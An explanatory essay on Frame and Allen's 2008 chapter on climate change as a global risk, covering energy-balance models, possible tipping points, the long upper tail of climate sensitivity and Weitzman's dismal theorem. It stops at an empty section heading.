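# Frame and Allen's 2008 chapter on climate change as a global risk, and the fat tail of climate sensitivity

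## What does Frame and Allen's chapter argue?

"Climate change and global risk", by the climate scientists David Frame and Myles Allen, is chapter 13 of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection in which specialists assess dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Frame and Allen explain how the Earth warms in response to greenhouse gases, list ways the warming could turn out much worse than climate models project, and ask how policy should account for possibilities that nobody can quantify.

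Frame and Allen had both run climateprediction.net, a project that distributes climate simulations across the public's computers. Frame trained in physics and philosophy and spent two years as a policy analyst at the New Zealand Treasury. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Professor David Frame*, he was later a lead author for the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Allen introduced the idea of a finite carbon budget at a workshop in 2005, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Myles Allen*. Such a budget implies that warming stops only when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero.

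Bostrom and Ćirković grade the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which includes everyone who could exist later. Intensity runs from imperceptible to endurable (significant harm that does not completely destroy quality of life) to terminal (death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). A global catastrophic risk is global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in intensity. Existential risks are an especially severe subset that threaten the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic reduction in its quality of life compared with what would have been possible. As a rough guide, the editors would count a disaster that killed 10 million people but not one that killed 10,000. Most people can therefore survive a global catastrophe,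 which is important for understanding the chapter's last page.

Radiative forcing, F, is a change in the Earth's energy budget, in watts per square metre, that drives warming or cooling. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra energy the Earth sheds per degree of warming. Climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual global mean warming from a sustained doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance of S exceeding 10°C is a quarter of the chance of S exceeding 5°C. With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding 20°C is then a sixteenth of the chance of exceeding 10°C. With one common kind of fat tail, it is still a quarter. Frame and Allen never use the term "fat tail" in this chapter, which makes a different argument. The fat-tail argument about climate comes from other papers,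 including some of their own.

### A climate model in one line

Frame and Allen start from energy balance:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

T is the rise in global mean temperature, and C is the heat capacity of the system, which is mostly the ocean's. Forcing adds energy to the system, and the Earth loses more energy as it warms. If F stays constant, T rises until the two balance, when dT/dt is zero and T = F/λ. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.5 to 4.0 watts per square metre in most large climate models. If the forcing is 3.7 and λ is 1.23, a conventional pair of values, S is about 3°C.

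For a constant forcing that begins at time zero, the full solution is

$$T(t) = \frac{F}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t/C}\right)$$

Halving λ doubles both the eventual warming and the time needed to approach it, but does not change the initial rate of warming, F/C. This is one reason why a few decades of thermometer readings leave the eventual warming so uncertain.

Forcing rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. Frame and Allen also discuss natural influences, mainly to set them aside. They put the current change in solar forcing at 0.12 watts per square metre, compared with a net human contribution of 1.6. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a peak cooling effect of about 3 watts per square metre, but the particles stay in the stratosphere for only about four years. They give a 20% chance of an eruption on that scale in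 the following decade, and treat even much larger ones as temporary interruptions of the trend.

Frame and Allen's main finding is that the warming should be smooth. Given the greenhouse gas levels that people expected for this century, both the one-line model and the general circulation models, which simulate clouds, winds and oceans in over a million lines of code, produce roughly 1.5°C to 5.8°C of warming over the century. No best-guess model, the version its builders consider most realistic, shows a sudden disruption of global mean temperature. Frame and Allen call this picture linear, meaning that a bit more forcing brings a bit more warming, with no jumps. Linear warming could still be very large, since 5.8°C in a century would be an enormous change.

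Frame and Allen point out that adjusting C and λ can make the small model mimic virtually any model whose feedbacks scale in proportion to warming, and nearly all the best-guess models are of that type. The small model's match with the large ones therefore shows that the large models are close to linear, but it can't establish that the planet's climate is too.

The chapter only briefly discusses the chance that S is very high. Frame and Allen report that studies agree fairly well on the lower bound and median of S but disagree considerably about the upper bound, which depends on the data, the weighting, the sampling and the form of the model. They do not explain why estimates of S extend further upward than downward, or discuss how a sensitivity of 8°C would affect people.

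### How the model could be wrong

The catastrophes in the chapter come from somewhere else. Frame and Allen describe two ways in which projections could fail "even if we knew the climate sensitivity". The forcing might depend on temperature, because warming releases greenhouse gases that nobody emitted or weakens the forests and oceans that absorb them:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F(T) - \lambda T$$

Or the feedbacks might depend on temperature, because the Earth becomes worse at shedding heat once it has warmed past some point:

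$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda(T)\,T$$

A mild version of either failure is not much of a surprise. Suppose warming releases enough carbon to add g watts per degree. Then F + gT − λT equals F − (λ − g)T, so the planet behaves like one with a smaller λ. With g at 0.2, the 3.0°C above becomes 3.6°C. In this case the two failures are equivalent. Frame and Allen give a different reason for admitting that the separation is "a little artificial", which is that most processes that alter feedbacks would also alter the carbon cycle.

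Frame and Allen also plot an arbitrary example with a threshold, in which λ changes once warming passes 2.5°C and the smooth rise in temperature suddenly steepens. Suppose λ drops from 1.23 to 0.9 at that point (invented numbers, like theirs). A steady forcing of 3.0 watts brings 2.4°C of warming and never reaches the threshold. A forcing of 3.1 watts crosses it and brings 3.4°C, so an extra tenth of a watt adds a full degree. That warming is also hard to undo, because cutting the forcing back to 3.0 watts still leaves 3.3°C, and the forcing has to fall below 2.25 watts to bring warming back under the threshold.

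The table lists the chapter's candidates for such surprises, with F marking a change in forcing and λ a change in feedbacks. The right-hand column gives the nearest ratings from *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whether change in each system could sustain itself past some threshold. The ratings' confidence levels refer to whether a system *can* tip under plausible conditions in the coming centuries to millennia, not to the probability that it will.

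| Mechanism in the chapter | What would happen | Term | Rating in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane hydrates | Warmer sea water frees methane locked in the sea bed | F | Subsea permafrost, which holds some of the hydrate: not a tipping system (medium confidence) |
| Permafrost on land | Thawing ground releases methane | F | Regional tipping (medium); no global tipping point (medium) |
| Tropical forest dieback | The Amazon dries and absorbs less carbon dioxide | F | Amazon: local (high), regional (medium), continental (low) |
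| Ocean acidification | Plankton remove less carbon from the water | F | Sinking of organic matter: not a tipping system (medium) |
| Atlantic overturning | Fresh water from Greenland weakens the circulation | λ | Can tip (medium) |
| Clouds and water vapour | Cloud changes amplify the warming, or offset it | λ | Tropical clouds and circulation: not a tipping system (medium) |

One entry, the "iris effect", would be good news. As Frame and Allen describe it, tropical cloud cover increases as the Earth warms and reflects enough sunlight to cancel much of the expected warming.

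Methane hydrates are the most dramatic item in the chapter, and the one that has held up worst against later research. A hydrate is an ice-like solid of methane and water that is stable only in a narrow range of pressure and temperature. Frame and Allen report the "clathrate gun" hypothesis that a sudden release of this methane may have caused the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 251 million years ago. But *Methane hydrate stability and anthropogenic climate change* (2007) had already concluded that most of any future release would take place over millennia, because most hydrate lies too deep for warming to reach it quickly. A decade later, the US Geological Survey's *Gas Hydrate Breakdown Unlikely to Cause Massive Greenhouse Gas Release* (2017) reported that large amounts of the gas were unlikely to reach the atmosphere. In Eos's *Could Subsea Methane Hydrates Be a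 Warming Tipping Point?*, Carolyn Ruppel and John Kessler say that hydrate is breaking down in some places now, but their review found no evidence so far of a tipping point.

Permafrost on land appears to release carbon steadily rather than in a sudden burst. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite simulations in which it emits 0.3 to 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, against about 10 billion from fossil fuels. The Amazon, however, now looks more vulnerable than before. They lowered the bottom of its threshold range from 2°C to 1.5°C of global warming, chiefly because deforestation and heat make each other worse.

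Scientists still disagree about the Atlantic overturning, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Frame and Allen wrote that there was strong evidence for past disruptions, which plunged Europe into an ice age for another thousand years. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 experts in June 2026. The participants agreed that the case for total collapses in the past is less robust than people once thought, although the circulation almost certainly changed. They also broadly agreed that human influence will weaken the overturning, but they were divided on whether it will tip under realistic forcing. The organisers also doubt the usual experiment, in which modellers add fresh water to the North Atlantic, because a warming atmosphere that stops the ocean from losing heat may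 be the more likely trigger.

The overturning also fits awkwardly into the chapter's scheme. It mostly moves heat around, so its collapse could be a disaster for Europe but change the global mean temperature only modestly. A finding that the global mean will rise smoothly doesn't rule out such a disaster.

Frame and Allen regard all these surprises as unlikely but say they cannot tell how unlikely. The deep past is the obvious place to look for evidence, since some of them may have happened then, but reconstructing a whole climate from tree rings and ice cores is difficult. Older records are sparser, and there are almost none for the oceans. The forcings are also uncertain. For example, nobody knows exactly how large or how reflective the ice sheets were. The models have faults as well, and at the time of writing they had done little to narrow the estimates of even global averages for the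 last ice age.

### A carbon price or a cap

All this matters for policy because of an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman, in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). It is the only paper of his that Frame and Allen cite; the dismal theorem, his later result about extreme losses, does not come up. A regulator who is unsure what it costs to cut pollution can fix its price with a tax and accept uncertainty about the amount, or fix the amount with permits and accept uncertainty about the price. Let b be the rate at which the benefit of one more tonne of cuts declines as cuts grow, c the rate at which the cost of one more tonne rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. With straight-line curves, the expected advantage of the tax over the permits is

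$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(c - b)}{2c^2}$$

so the tax is better whenever c is larger than b.

If climate change is smooth, each tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the next, so b is small and getting the price right matters more than hitting a particular quantity. Frame and Allen accept that the best-guess models support this conclusion. If there is a threshold, the tonne that pushes the climate past it does vastly more harm than the one before, so b is large near the threshold and overpaying for cuts is better than missing the target. A real threat of catastrophe would therefore favour a limit on quantity.

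Choosing the limit is difficult. Frame and Allen cite a survey in which experts put the probability that the Atlantic overturning would collapse under 4°C of warming at anywhere from about 0% to 60%. The overturning is one of the better understood risks; for hydrates, forests and permafrost, they doubt that anyone could estimate the odds even to within several orders of magnitude. Governments also do not control temperature directly. They influence emissions, which determine concentrations, which determine forcing, which determines warming. Most of these steps are uncertain (for a doubling, the uncertainty from the carbon cycle alone is about 30% of the emissions). Frame and Allen complain that European policymakers pick a temperature target arbitrarily and then work backwards through these steps to emissions.

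They don't recommend either instrument, and they leave out a complication that weakens the case for the cap. Suppose the cliff is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2°C and 6°C. Each extra tenth of a degree then adds the same probability of going over, so the *expected* harm climbs steadily instead of jumping at one temperature. The possibility of catastrophe still justifies a much higher carbon price, but it favours a fixed limit only if somebody knows roughly where the cliff is. According to a Utrecht University text in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (2026), the overturning may have no fixed breaking temperature, because the speed of warming could decide whether it survives. In that case, a limit on the total would target the wrong variable.

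Frame and Allen say that we understand the probability of these catastrophes too poorly to factor them reliably into our decisions. That is a fair description of the science in 2008, but it doesn't tell a decision maker what to do. Leaving the catastrophes out of the calculation in effect gives them a probability of zero.

### "Tough, but endurable"

Frame and Allen conclude that warming of 4°C would probably count as dangerous on most measures, but not necessarily as a "terminal threat". They expect the problems it leaves to our descendants to be "tough, but endurable".

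The word "dangerous" comes from the United Nations climate convention, which commits governments to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate. Frame and Allen find the term slippery, since what counts as dangerous depends on whether one is worried about coral reefs, polar bears or small islands. "Terminal" and "endurable" are the book's own grades, and Frame and Allen refer to them explicitly. They claim only that 4°C is "not necessarily" a terminal threat. They do not rule out tens of millions of deaths, and endurable harm on a global or trans-generational scale is still a global catastrophe by the editors' definition.

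Frame and Allen also offer little support for their verdict of "endurable". The chapter briefly lists regional changes (more hot extremes, heavier precipitation, less snow and sea ice) and discusses how communities might adapt, but says that both the damages and the costs are extremely hard to quantify. It doesn't estimate deaths, harvests or migration at 4°C. The verdict therefore deserves about as much weight as one would give to the judgement of two people who knew the physics well.

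Some of the chapter's tone may be a reaction to the public debate of the time. Frame and Allen open by noting that pandemics and asteroid strikes may do much worse damage than climate change but get less press attention, and they quote the climate scientist Mike Hulme's complaint about the "discourse of catastrophe". In the abstract of a conference talk, *Climate Change, Catastrophe and Uncertainty*, Frame places speculation about existential climate risk well outside established scientific knowledge.

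The book's introduction and foreword emphasize extreme scenarios more than the chapter does. In the introduction, Bostrom and Ćirković say that the chapter gives particular attention to low-probability, high-impact scenarios, which they say are arguably the greatest cause for concern. That summary is generous, because the chapter's stated aim is to explain catastrophic climate change through the mainstream view that warming will be essentially linear, and only about three of its twenty-two pages, including references, discuss extreme scenarios. Martin Rees goes further in the foreword, arguing that policymakers should give most weight to the worst case, a runaway process that makes much of the Earth uninhabitable. Frame and Allen never assess that case. Their verdict covers only 4°C of warming, although their own range for the century reaches 5.8°C, and they give no verdict on the possibility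 that S is far above the usual estimates.

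## Why is very high climate sensitivity hard to rule out?

In October 2007, a year before the chapter came out, Roe and Baker's paper "Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?" appeared in *Science* and explained why estimates of climate sensitivity have a long tail on the high side. In a commentary in the same issue, "Call Off the Quest", Allen and Frame argued that scientists should stop looking for an upper bound.

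### How a bell curve turns into a long tail

Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks add to this. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Roe and Baker write f, the feedback factor, for the share of the warming signal that such processes return to the system. The first 1.2°C brings a further 1.2f, which brings a further 1.2f², and so on:

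$$S = 1.2\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

A feedback factor (f) of 0.5 gives a climate sensitivity (S) of 2.4°C, 0.65 gives 3.4°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. When f is high, a small error in f produces a large error in S.

Roe and Baker use λ for the warming per watt of forcing, which is the reciprocal of the chapter's λ. The chapter's λ is about 3.1 × (1 − f), so a planet with f close to 1 sheds hardly any extra heat as it warms.

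The factors for separate feedbacks add up, but the warming each feedback causes depends on the others. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker use, water vapour (with a related change in how temperature falls with height) contributes 0.31 to f, clouds 0.22, and snow and ice 0.09. Water vapour alone would add 0.5°C to the original 1.2°C, but it adds 1.4°C when the other two feedbacks are also present. Clouds account for most of the disagreement between the models.

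Roe and Baker's main example gives f a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The 5th percentile of f, 0.44, gives an S of 2.1°C, the median gives 3.4°C, and the 95th percentile, 0.86, gives 8.8°C. The symmetric uncertainty in f therefore produces a lopsided uncertainty in S, whose 95th percentile is four times as far from the median as its 5th. The chance that S exceeds 4.5°C is about one in four.

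To get the whole curve, multiply the density of f by the rate at which f changes with S:

$$h_S(S) = \frac{1.2}{S^2}\; h_f\!\left(1 - \frac{1.2}{S}\right)$$

As S grows, the value inside the brackets approaches 1, so the last factor approaches the density that the bell curve gives to f = 1. If that density is more than zero, the density of S eventually falls only as 1/S², and doubling a threshold only halves the chance of exceeding it. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, point out that such a distribution has no finite mean. In Roe and Baker's example, the 1/S² pattern appears only at several tens of degrees, so raising the threshold from 10°C to 20°C still reduces the chance of exceeding it by almost three quarters.

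So the fattest part of the tail depends on what happens at f = 1, where the linear model stops making physical sense. The formula gives an infinite S at f = 1 and a negative S above it. Roe and Baker label values of 1 or more "unphysical". The climate scientist James Annan objected in a blog post, *roe and baker* (2007), that a bell curve cut off at 1 is hard to justify.

A slight bend in the straight line is enough to remove the infinity. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, let the planet shed an extra aT² watts on top of the linear term. At f = 1 the warming is then √(3.7/a) degrees instead of infinite. From published studies they find that a is at most 0.06, which gives about 8°C. If a were 0.02, it would be 14°C. The skew survives, however: with a at 0.06, the upper limit is still 2.8 times as far from the median as the lower one. An S of 8°C therefore deserves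 to be taken seriously on this evidence in a way that an S of 80°C does not. (If feedbacks strengthen with warming, as in the chapter's λ(T) case, a is negative and the bend makes things worse.)

### Would better knowledge of feedbacks help?

Roe and Baker also concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of S, because they found that the chance of S falling between 4.5°C and 8°C hardly changes as the uncertainty in f shrinks.

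Hannart and colleagues reproduced this result but denied that it supports the conclusion. With the mean of f at 0.65, they found that the probability that S falls in the fixed interval stays between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of f drops from 0.20 to 0.10. But this probability is a poor measure of spread. When a curve is very wide, narrowing it moves probability into the interval from above about as fast as it moves probability out at the bottom. By ordinary measures, the spread of S is roughly 9.8 times the spread of f and shrinks along with it.

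Halving the standard deviation in the main example, from 0.13 to 0.065, lowers the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity from nearly 9°C to 4.9°C, and the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C from 26% to 10%.

Roe and Armour replied that halving the uncertainty in f would be hard. Making the distribution of S symmetric would require cutting that uncertainty about ten-thousandfold. They also denied that the earlier result was a mathematical artefact unconnected to climate, because measurements of the Earth's energy budget give the same lopsided shape without any feedback model. That is a good defence of the skew, but it doesn't support the claim that learning about feedbacks has little effect. The two sides still disagreed about how much anyone was likely to learn.

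### "Call Off the Quest"

Allen and Frame's commentary starts from a practical difficulty: present observations barely separate an S of 4°C from an S above 6°C. Roe and Armour's energy-budget figures show how bad the problem was. If T is the warming so far, F the forcing and H the heat still flowing into the ocean, then

$$S = \frac{3.7\,T}{F - H}$$

Frame and Allen put the warming so far, T, at 0.76°C, which is fairly well known. The net forcing, F − H, is less certain, at 0.90 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.55. These central values give a climate sensitivity, S, of 3.1°C. Raising the net forcing by one standard deviation lowers S to 1.9°C, while reducing it by the same amount raises S to 8.0°C. Most of the uncertainty comes from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and offset an unknown share of the forcing from greenhouse gases. If they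 offset most of it, a small net forcing has produced all the warming so far, and the climate must be very sensitive.

If climate sensitivity (S) is 4°C, the Earth sheds an extra 0.93 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. If S is 6°C, it sheds 0.62. After 0.76°C of warming, the two cases differ by less than a quarter of a watt per square metre, which is under half the standard deviation in the energy budget. This method gives 5th and 95th percentiles for S of 1.5°C and 12.1°C.

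Allen and Frame add that a world 4°C warmer would be so unlike ours that it would be hard to say where the warming would stop. Annan called this argument bizarre because the published estimates, including Roe and Baker's, describe how strongly the present climate responds and would be just as skewed if that response were perfectly linear. He is right about how the estimates were derived, but Allen and Frame's remark makes more sense as a warning that feedbacks could change as the climate warms, which is a separate reason for doubt.

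### Starting assumptions

If the observations constrain high values so weakly, the estimate depends on what one believed beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, one multiplies a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, by the likelihood, how well each value explains the data. Many researchers wanted a prior that expressed ignorance and made all values of S equally likely. One could just as well make all values of f equally likely, and Roe and Baker note that their formula does this in effect.

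If all values of S are equally likely, S is twice as likely to lie between 6°C and 10°C as between 2°C and 4°C, but if all values of f are equally likely, it is only about a quarter as likely. Allen and Frame point out that the first assumption gives the higher upper bound. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) had already shown that estimates of S depend critically on prior assumptions. Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), a critic's post, discusses a graph by Frame and Allen in which a flat prior on S gives a 95% bound more than twice as high as a flat prior on the quantities that scientists observe.

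A worse defect of a flat prior on S is that it needs an arbitrary cut-off. As S rises, f approaches 1 and the fit to the data stops getting noticeably worse, so the likelihood levels off above zero. With a flat prior, the total probability is then infinite unless someone sets an upper limit on S. If the data give f the bell curve from Roe and Baker's example and the prior is flat up to 10°C, the 95th percentile of S is about 9°C. Extending the prior to 20°C raises it to about 17°C, so the result depends mostly on the cut-off.

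Annan and his colleague Julia Hargreaves argued against this practice for years. In a paper whose abstract Annan reprinted in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), they argue that a flat prior on S cannot yield meaningful results, and that more reasonable assumptions put the 95% limit close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C. Their alternative prior is a curve meant to resemble pessimistic expert opinion. Annan admits that it is "fairly pathological" too, because it also has a long tail, and he offers no simple rule for choosing a prior. But the choice can't be avoided, because Annan and Hargreaves (2020) found that several calculations of S that had seemed to come straight from observations also relied on unstated priors.

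In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), the climatologist Judith Curry took the problem as a reason to give up on probabilities for S altogether. She argued that scientists know too little to justify Bayesian methods, and that a confident upper limit might be falsely reassuring. This seems too strong, because the prior, which matters a great deal when the data are weak, matters much less when several kinds of data agree.

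### A target that can change

Allen and Frame had a different reason for not worrying about the upper bound. Suppose governments aim to hold carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, about 1.6 times its pre-industrial level. The eventual warming is then 0.68 times S, or 2.1°C if S is 3°C, 4.1°C if S is 6°C and 5.5°C if S is 8°C. But warming would reach the highest figures only if governments kept to 450 for a very long time while the planet continued to heat up. If they revise the target in 2050 based on the warming seen by then, they don't need to know today whether S is 4°C or 8°C.

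This argument is stronger because warming is slower when S is high. In the chapter's one-line model, doubling S doubles both the eventual warming and the response time, C/λ. Suppose, for illustration, that the response time is 30 years when S is 3°C. Fifty years after a sudden jump to 450 parts per million, the planet has warmed by 1.7°C if S is 3°C and by 2.3°C if S is 6°C, although the eventual difference is more than 2°C. Roe and Armour also stress that very high temperatures would occur only on the longest time scales, possibly thousands of years from now.

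However, slow warming also makes high sensitivity harder to detect. In 2050 these two planets would differ by only about half a degree, and aerosols would still obscure the difference. Keeping warming to 2°C requires a carbon dioxide concentration of about 445 parts per million if S is 3°C but about 350 if S is 6°C, and the air already holds more than 420. To meet the lower target, people would have to remove carbon dioxide on a huge scale or wait while the oceans and forests absorbed it. Allen and Frame's argument therefore depends on the world being able to change course before it crosses one of the chapter's thresholds.

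### Combining the evidence

Annan and Hargreaves (2006) combined three kinds of evidence in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*. They objected that most estimates with long tails used only one kind and in effect ignored the rest.

The warming of the twentieth century gave a 95% range of 1°C to 10°C for climate sensitivity. The cooling after volcanic eruptions gave 1.5°C to 6°C, because the climate recovered quickly after each eruption and a very sensitive climate should take many years. The last ice age, when the planet was about 3°C to 9°C colder under a negative forcing of 6 to 11 watts per square metre, gave an upper limit of 6.1°C. Even an implausible pairing of 10°C of cooling with only 5 watts per square metre would imply a sensitivity of only 7.6°C.

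None of these lines of evidence rules out an S of 6°C, but together they make it much less likely. If three independent records each make an S of 6°C a third as likely as an S of 3°C, multiplying the three ratios makes it a twenty-seventh as likely. Annan and Hargreaves combined three lines of evidence and got a range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C, with less than a 5% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. When they made all three lines as weak as the weakest, the chance of exceeding 6°C was still below 4%.

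Multiplying the estimates assumes that they are independent. If the same climate model error affects the estimates from both volcanoes and the ice age, multiplying them counts the evidence twice. Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010) criticised the assumption in *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"*. Annan and Hargreaves (2011) defended it as a reasonable approximation in *Reply to Henriksson et al.'s comment*. Roe and Armour agreed that combining estimates can narrow the tail, but thought it very difficult to establish how independent they are.

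### Where the tail stands now

The IPCC was slow to adopt this approach. Its Fourth Assessment Report (AR4, 2007), which Pearce (2013) quotes, set no "very likely" upper limit. Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, described fundamental difficulties in ruling out higher values, a view many shared. The Fifth Assessment Report (AR5, 2013) gave no best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. The Sixth Assessment Report (AR6, 2021) reached similar figures.

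In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a chance of at least two in three and "very likely" at least nine in ten.

| Assessment | Likely range of S | Very likely range of S |
|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | 2–4.5°C | above 1.5°C |
| AR5 (2013) | 1.5–4.5°C | below 6°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues (2020) | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| AR6 (2021) | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Sherwood and colleagues also tried less favourable assumptions, which widened their outer range to 2.0–5.7°C. Evidence from past climates, above all the last ice age, did the most to exclude high values. Better understanding of clouds also helped, but the recent warming record did little to rule out high values, for much the same reasons as in 2007.

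The change looks modest in terms of f. Roe and Baker's example runs from 0.44 to 0.86, and AR6's very likely range runs from 0.40 to 0.76. Lowering the top of the range by 0.10 is enough to cut the upper limit on S from nearly 9°C to 5°C, because S rises steeply with f when f is high. For the same reason, moving the top of the range from 0.76 back up to 0.80 would raise the limit to 6°C.

The main case for a higher sensitivity than AR6's estimate comes from James Hansen, the former NASA climate scientist. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), Hansen and colleagues argue that S is about 4.5°C, which is above AR6's likely range but inside its very likely range. They think aerosols were hiding more of the greenhouse effect than the IPCC assumed, so a smaller net forcing produced the observed warming. The disagreement is again about net forcing, the weak point in the energy-budget formula.

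A newer test uses satellites, which since 2001 have tracked the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it gives off. The gap has widened. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, split the trend into absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat and compared both with climate models. Every model with an S of 2.93°C or below fell outside the observed range. For models with an S of 2.5°C to fit the observations, their trend in aerosol forcing would have to be too small by at least half. The total imbalance trend showed no clear relationship with S, and models with an S of 4°C or more were widely scattered.

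This result is evidence against low values rather than for very high ones, but it would still make very high values more probable. If 5% of the probability lies above 5°C and almost half lies below 2.93°C, then ruling out everything below 2.93°C nearly doubles the probability above 5°C. However, one study of imperfect models is not enough to justify ruling out those lower values completely.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, looked at the average size of the imbalance from 2001 to 2025 instead of its trend. Across the 28 models with a known S, those between 3°C and 5°C matched it best. Most models had too small a trend, which could support Hansen, but many of them overestimated the imbalance in the early years and underestimated it later. Bimpiri and colleagues think natural swings in the Pacific, or errors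 in the forcing fed to the models, explain this better than an underestimated S. More years of data should help separate these explanations.

All the ranges in the table leave out carbon that the warming might release. The definition of S holds carbon dioxide at twice its old level, so extra methane doesn't count towards it, as Annan told a reader who asked about thawing tundra. The 5°C limit applies to a doubling from any cause, and the chapter's F(T) surprises could push the atmosphere well past a doubling.

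## What does Weitzman's dismal theorem add, and does it hold?

Scientists can show that S has a long upper tail, but that doesn't settle how much it is worth paying to avoid the outcomes in that tail. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, whose 1974 paper underlies the chapter's comparison of taxes and permits, took up this question. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem. If people must learn the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as the bound on possible loss is removed.

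To explain why estimates of S have fat tails, Weitzman quotes Frame and Allen's remark in "Call Off the Quest" about a world 4°C warmer. The paper doesn't cite their 2008 chapter.

### From a bell curve to an infinite price

Let c be consumption about two centuries from now, as a multiple of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman starts from the usual assumption that one more unit is worth c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, people who consume half as much value an extra unit four times as much, and people left with 1% value it 10,000 times as much. The amount of today's consumption worth giving up for one sure unit in the future is then

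$$P = \beta\,E\!\left[c^{-\eta}\right]$$

where β is a discount for the passage of time. Suppose the logarithm of c follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The price is finite:

$$P = \beta\,e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Economists routinely use this formula, but they don't know σ and have to estimate it from n observations and a prior, which Weitzman takes to be proportional to σ^(−k). Each candidate value of σ gives a different bell curve, and the forecast is an average of these curves. Very wide curves are improbable, but they supply nearly all the probability far from the centre. The average is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.

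Let x = −ln c measure the size of the loss, so that x = 1 leaves 37% of today's consumption and x = 5 leaves 0.7%. For large x, the probability density falls roughly as x^(−(n+k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(ηx). Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power of x, so P is infinite however large n is.

If n + k is 10 and η is 2, the product of the two terms shrinks until x reaches about 5, and only then starts to grow. If n + k is 50, it starts to grow at about x = 25, when people consume roughly a seventy-billionth of what they do now. More data never removes the infinity, but with enough data the infinity comes only from losses that no living population could experience.

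The result holds for a wide range of starting distributions with an unknown scale, not just the bell curve, and for any utility function whose risk aversion stays above some positive level. A prior that falls faster than any power of σ would avoid it. Weitzman replies that the answer would then depend on that prior, which is the same problem that affected estimates of S.

However, the theorem does not model the climate. Weitzman says he pretends that people learn about damage by directly observing its effect on consumption, and σ is only loosely analogous to S. Physical knowledge about how the Earth sheds heat could thin the tail, but it enters his model only through the single number k.

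### What survival is worth

To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a floor, D, below which people die. He ties it to the catastrophe value, V, the rate at which society trades consumption against the risk of its own destruction. Someone who would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has a V of 100, roughly what studies of individuals find. Weitzman presumes that the figure for a whole civilisation is much higher, and also tries 1,000. With η at 2,

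$$D = \frac{1}{1+V}$$

so the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if V is 100 and 0.1% if V is 1,000. An extra unit at the floor is worth about 10,000 times its present value in the first case and a million times in the second. As V grows without limit, D approaches zero and P approaches infinity.

Weitzman's worked example asks what share of consumption people would pay to remove a life-ending catastrophe of probability q. With η at 2, giving up a share w costs w/(1 − w) in utility, and the catastrophe costs qV on average. Setting the two equal gives

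$$w = \frac{qV}{1+qV}$$

If q is 0.005 and V is 1,000, the share is 83%. If V is 100, it is 33%.

The result in this example depends only on the product qV, so a risk of 0.0005 with a V of 1,000 is also worth 33%. The example doesn't need a fat tail, and the tail's shape matters here only because it helps determine q. The answer also depends heavily on V, which nobody has measured for a civilisation.

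Weitzman also suggests that the dispute over discount rates may matter less than the dispute over catastrophe. He is right in the limit, because a large enough V outweighs any fixed discount. But at a V of 1,000, the discount rate still matters a great deal. If the catastrophe is two centuries away and consumption otherwise stays at today's level, discounting future welfare by 1% a year lowers the share from an undiscounted 83% to about 41%, and discounting by 2% a year lowers it to 9%.

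### The climate inputs

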